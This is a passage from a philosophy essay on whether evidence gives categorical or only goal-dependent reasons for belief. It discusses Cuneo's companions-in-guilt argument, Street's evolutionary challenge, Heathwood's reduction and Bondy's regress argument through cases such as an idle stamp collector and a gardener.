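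Chappell replies that Indy isn't really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, because he hardly suffers on them. In a dungeon without a calendar, Indy could tell that it was Tuesday because he had stopped minding the pain. In a fair test, the day must not affect how much he suffers. Suppose Indy must choose between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, when a machine will make him think it is Wednesday so that his detachment never begins. If he chooses Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays, but if he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's original hedonist.

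One can test indifference to accuracy in the same way. Suppose the collector can have either an accurate belief about the number of buttons in a sealed jar, or an inaccurate belief and one extra stamp. If nobody will ever open the jar and neither belief will affect anything else, the collector takes the stamp.

The test removes every practical benefit of accuracy, as Chappell's test removes Indy's detachment. But the hedonist still faces agony, while the collector only believes a wrong number, so few people would feel strongly that the collector had chosen badly.

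A Humean can explain this difference by pointing out that people hate pain and care very little about buttons. Someone who believes that reasons don't depend on desires can say that pain gives stronger reasons than inaccuracy does. Both explanations fit the example, so judgments about the hedonist give little support to any verdict on the collector.

### Whether moral and epistemic reasons stand or fall together

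The charge that the collector ignores a categorical reason requires only that evidence gives the collector a reason to believe something whether or not it cares about accuracy. Realists, in the sense used here, hold that some reasons don't depend on what an agent wants or values, which Humeans deny.

Many people are realists about at least some moral reasons. Suppose a man enjoys frightening children, and nothing he wants would be served if he stopped. It is natural to say that he has a reason to stop anyway. Terence Cuneo's *The Normative Web* (2007) links this judgment to the debate about belief with an argument for moral realism:

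1. If there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts.
2. There are epistemic facts.
3. Therefore, there are moral facts.

An example of an epistemic fact would be that someone's evidence gives her a reason to hold a belief. Cuneo defends the first premise by arguing that moral and epistemic facts share the features that make skeptics suspicious of morality. Both kinds of fact seem to apply to people regardless of what they want, and neither fits easily into a scientific picture of the world. He defends the second by arguing that a philosopher who claims that nobody has reason to believe anything must either offer reasons for the claim, which would contradict it, or offer none, in which case nobody needs to accept it.

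If Cuneo is right, the idle collector is harder to excuse. A Humean who says the collector has no reason to give up its belief, because nothing it wants depends on auction prices, seems to have to excuse the man who frightens children on the same grounds.

Street accepts this consequence in *Evolution and the Normativity of Epistemic Reasons* (2009). She had argued that evolution shaped our judgments about what to do, and that realists can't explain why these judgments would match truths independent of our attitudes. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a philosophy course handout, describes the common response that the same argument would lead to the absurd conclusion that no reasons for belief are independent of our attitudes. Street answers that reasons for belief depend on our attitudes too.

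In one of Street's examples, every tiger people have met was carnivorous, which seems to be a reason to believe the next one will be. Natural selection can explain why people expect this, since those who expected otherwise were more likely to be eaten. This explanation requires facts about tigers, but it doesn't seem to require a further fact that past tigers are a *reason* to believe anything. If there is such a fact, realists have to explain how people came to know it.

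Realists have several replies. One, noted in the handout, is that the explanation might not have to be causal, because people's judgments could be connected with the truth about reasons in some other way. Berker (2014) argues in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?* that we can learn very little from the evolutionary origins of our judgments about which theory of their nature is correct. *Street on evolution and the normativity of epistemic reasons* (2015) defends realism about epistemic reasons in particular.

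Street's own position may also be inconsistent. She has held that at least one judgment about practical reasons is true from every possible point of view, which is her theory that such reasons depend on an agent's point of view. According to *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, this conflicts with what she says about reasons for belief.

Other philosophers deny that moral and epistemic facts are alike. Chris Heathwood (2009) argued that epistemic facts reduce to ordinary facts about evidence and likelihood, while moral facts do not reduce to any ordinary facts. He used a test from G. E. Moore. Someone can sensibly ask, "This would cause the most happiness, but is it right?" It sounds much odder to ask, "My evidence makes it very likely that the bridge is closed, but do I have any epistemic reason to believe it?" If the second question makes no sense, then having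 an epistemic reason to believe something may just be having evidence that makes it likely.

Such a reduction has to refer to the *agent's* evidence. In an example from the handout, a man's fingerprints are all over a murder weapon, which makes him more likely to be the murderer. But a person who has never heard of him, the victim or the weapon has no reason to suspect him. If the reduction left out the agent's evidence, it would also imply that everyone has a decisive reason to believe every truth, since nothing makes a claim more likely than its being true.

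Street's example of a man named Ben suggests that Heathwood's question does make sense. Ben accepts that the conditions on the moon make intelligent life there very unlikely, but denies that this is a reason to believe there is none. He counts only how amusing a belief is as a reason for or against it, so he says that there is intelligent life on the moon. Street thinks this shows that Ben doesn't really believe there is. But Ben seems to understand the claim about reasons that he is denying. Heathwood could reply that Ben is asking whether he has a *practical* reason to hold the belief, which is a different question.

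If Heathwood is right, the idle collector has an epistemic reason to give up its belief that prices have doubled. But this means only that the belief is unlikely given the collector's evidence, which a Humean can accept without believing in categorical reasons. The case of the man who frightens children would then need separate discussion.

Christopher Cowie rejects the comparison with morality by defending instrumentalism, the view that epistemic reasons depend on people's goals. If he is right, epistemic reasons lack the feature that makes categorical moral reasons seem mysterious, so a skeptic can reject those moral reasons and keep the epistemic ones. But this reply works only if instrumentalists can answer Kelly's cases well, and their answers so far have been mixed.

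Cowie (2014) also argued that Cuneo's two premises are in tension. The more epistemic facts resemble the moral facts that skeptics reject, the less skeptics can take for granted that epistemic facts exist. Someone who doubts that anything could give the cruel man a reason to stop might reasonably also doubt that evidence could give anyone a reason to believe something.

The threat of self-contradiction is also weaker than it looks. A Humean who denies that there are categorical reasons to believe anything can still give a sound argument for her view. She can add that anyone who wants to know the truth has a reason to accept it. Her argument gives no such reason to a listener who has no use for the truth, but this is what her view implies.

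*On The Priority Of Epistemic Rationality* (2010), an earlier paper by Bondy, objects that if epistemic rationality depended on wanting the truth, people could escape arguments they disliked by not caring about the truth. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that whether an argument is good depends on the listener's goals. A Humean can avoid it by saying that the argument is good whoever hears it, and that the indifferent listener merely lacks a reason to be persuaded by it.

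### The regress argument

A Humean who criticizes the gardener says that, given the gardener's evidence, covering the seedlings was the better means. In 1996 Harvey Siegel argued that such criticism already relies on a non-instrumental relation between evidence and belief. Bondy turned this point into a regress argument.

He begins with Jim, who wants a pizza and can afford only one phone call. A sign on the nearest pizzeria says that it will be closed for another week, and Jim has no way of knowing that it has reopened early. Another pizzeria was open when he drove past. The rational choice is to call the second one, even though calling the first would also get him a pizza. An action is therefore a rational means only if Jim's evidence makes it rational for him to believe that it would work.

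Suppose now that *all* rationality is instrumental. Let *C* be the claim that calling the second pizzeria will get Jim a pizza. His call is rational only if it is rational for him to believe *C*. On this assumption, believing *C* must itself be a rational means to some goal, such as having true beliefs. By the same rule, it must be rational for him to believe *C*₂, the claim that believing *C* will serve that goal. Believing *C*₂ must then be a rational means too, so it must be rational for him to believe *C*₃, the claim that believing *C*₂ will serve the goal, and so on without end.

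Bondy answers philosophers who accept infinite chains of reasons by arguing that the claims in this chain soon become too complicated for anyone to believe, so nobody could have a rational belief at every stage. The chain also doesn't form a circle of mutually supporting beliefs, which other philosophers allow, because each stage needs a new belief about the previous one.

An instrumentalist could also drop the requirement that the believer be aware of what makes the belief rational. Bondy replies that the evidence would still have to make the belief rational, whether or not the believer was aware that it did.

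Richard Foley's theory offers a more promising response. On his account, a belief is epistemically rational if the believer would, after enough reflection, judge that it served the goal of having true beliefs and no false ones. This requires a judgment that would survive reflection, but not a further rational belief, so the regress stops. Bondy objects that someone could hold such a belief for bad reasons, in which case it wouldn't be rational. He also restates the argument without a regress. If a rational means is one that the agent can rationally believe will work, then defining rational belief as a rational means is circular.

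This is a strong argument against defining epistemic rationality by the agent's goals. But instrumentalists can accept it by giving up norm-instrumentalism and keeping source-instrumentalism. They can say that evidence supports *C* whatever Jim wants, much as two premises entail a conclusion. His hunger gives him a reason to care whether the second pizzeria is open and to believe what the evidence supports, but it doesn't make the pizzeria any more likely to be open.

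In reply to a critic, Chase Wrenn, Bondy says that Siegel's main point is about what epistemic rationality consists in, and that why it is valuable is a separate question. Siegel (2019) goes further in *Epistemic Rationality*. He accepts that beliefs can legitimately be assessed instrumentally, but argues that a categorical kind of normativity must accompany these assessments, partly because instrumental rationality depends on a non-instrumental relation to evidence. The instrumentalist answers that a relation can be independent of everyone's goals without giving anyone a reason. For example, the distance between two towns doesn't depend on what travelers want, but it gives a reason to leave early only to those who want to get from one to the other by a certain time.

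A realist can ask why Jim ought to follow the evidence about which call will get him a pizza. If the answer is always that doing so will help him get one, he seems to need a reason to believe that too, and the regress threatens to return. The instrumentalist can appeal to Carroll's tortoise. Jim doesn't need a further belief that it would be useful to draw the conclusion. He only has to draw it, as anyone who reasons must at some point. A realist who says that evidence gives categorical reasons has to allow this as well, since otherwise Jim would need to believe that his evidence is a reason, then that he has reason to believe that, and so on.

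The counter-inductor is a harder case for this answer. It also draws conclusions without further argument, but it draws the wrong ones. A Humean can object that it will lose stamps at the ordinary urn, but not if it gets lucky and wins. Its method then resembles the call to the pizzeria that happened to have reopened, and she can criticize it only by saying what the evidence supported. She has to hold that some ways of responding to evidence are better than others, even for an agent that rejects them and is getting what it wants. She can hold this if what makes them better is a matter of likelihood, but she can't derive it from the counter-inductor's goals.

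Realists also face this difficulty. The counter-inductor's forecasts are correct given its starting assumption about the urn, and even if everyone should follow the evidence, that doesn't settle which starting assumptions are reasonable.

Even if Siegel is right about means, the regress argument alone doesn't show that the idle collector is mistaken. It shows that an agent pursuing a goal must rely on evidence about how to achieve it, but the collector's belief about auction prices isn't about how to achieve anything it wants. A realist can say that it would be strange if evidence gave the collector a reason for beliefs about tomorrow's post but not for beliefs about yesterday's prices. The Humean replies that it is no stranger for evidence to matter only when the agent has a relevant goal than for a map to be useful only on a journey.

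### Where realists and Humeans still disagree

Suppose a realist and a Humean agree on everything in the table except whether some of the agents are ignoring a categorical reason. The realist grants that nobody is obliged to want accuracy for its own sake, so they no longer disagree about the collector's goals. They agree that the idle collector's belief is false and epistemically irrational, that the collector's evidence counts against it, and that giving it up would bring the collector no stamps.

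The realist and the Humean still disagree about whether the evidence gives the *collector* a reason to give up the belief. The realist says it does, and that the collector fails to respond to that reason if it keeps the belief. The Humean says that once we have described the evidence and the collector's goals, there is no further fact about whether the collector has such a reason. No experiment could settle this, because both expect the collector to behave the same way.

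Roger White (2007) suggested that instrumentalists can criticize the collector without appealing to a categorical reason. They can say that it would have reason to give up its belief if it wanted the truth, much as we can call a purchase financially foolish even if the buyer doesn't care about money. Bondy replies that the comparison seems convincing only because money is useful to people whether or not they care about it. Someone who hates coffee and brews a pot to pass off as motor oil isn't irrational if the coffee tastes terrible. A Humean can accept this too, because she claims only that the collector falls short of a standard, whereas the realist claims that it has a reason to meet that standard.

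The Humean and the realist both say the gardener has reason to believe there will be a frost tonight, but their explanations reflect the same disagreement. Suppose she sells her seedlings at nine o'clock, and nothing else she wants depends on the weather. The forecast is as well supported as before. The Humean thinks she lost her reason to believe it when she sold the seedlings, while the realist thinks she still has it.
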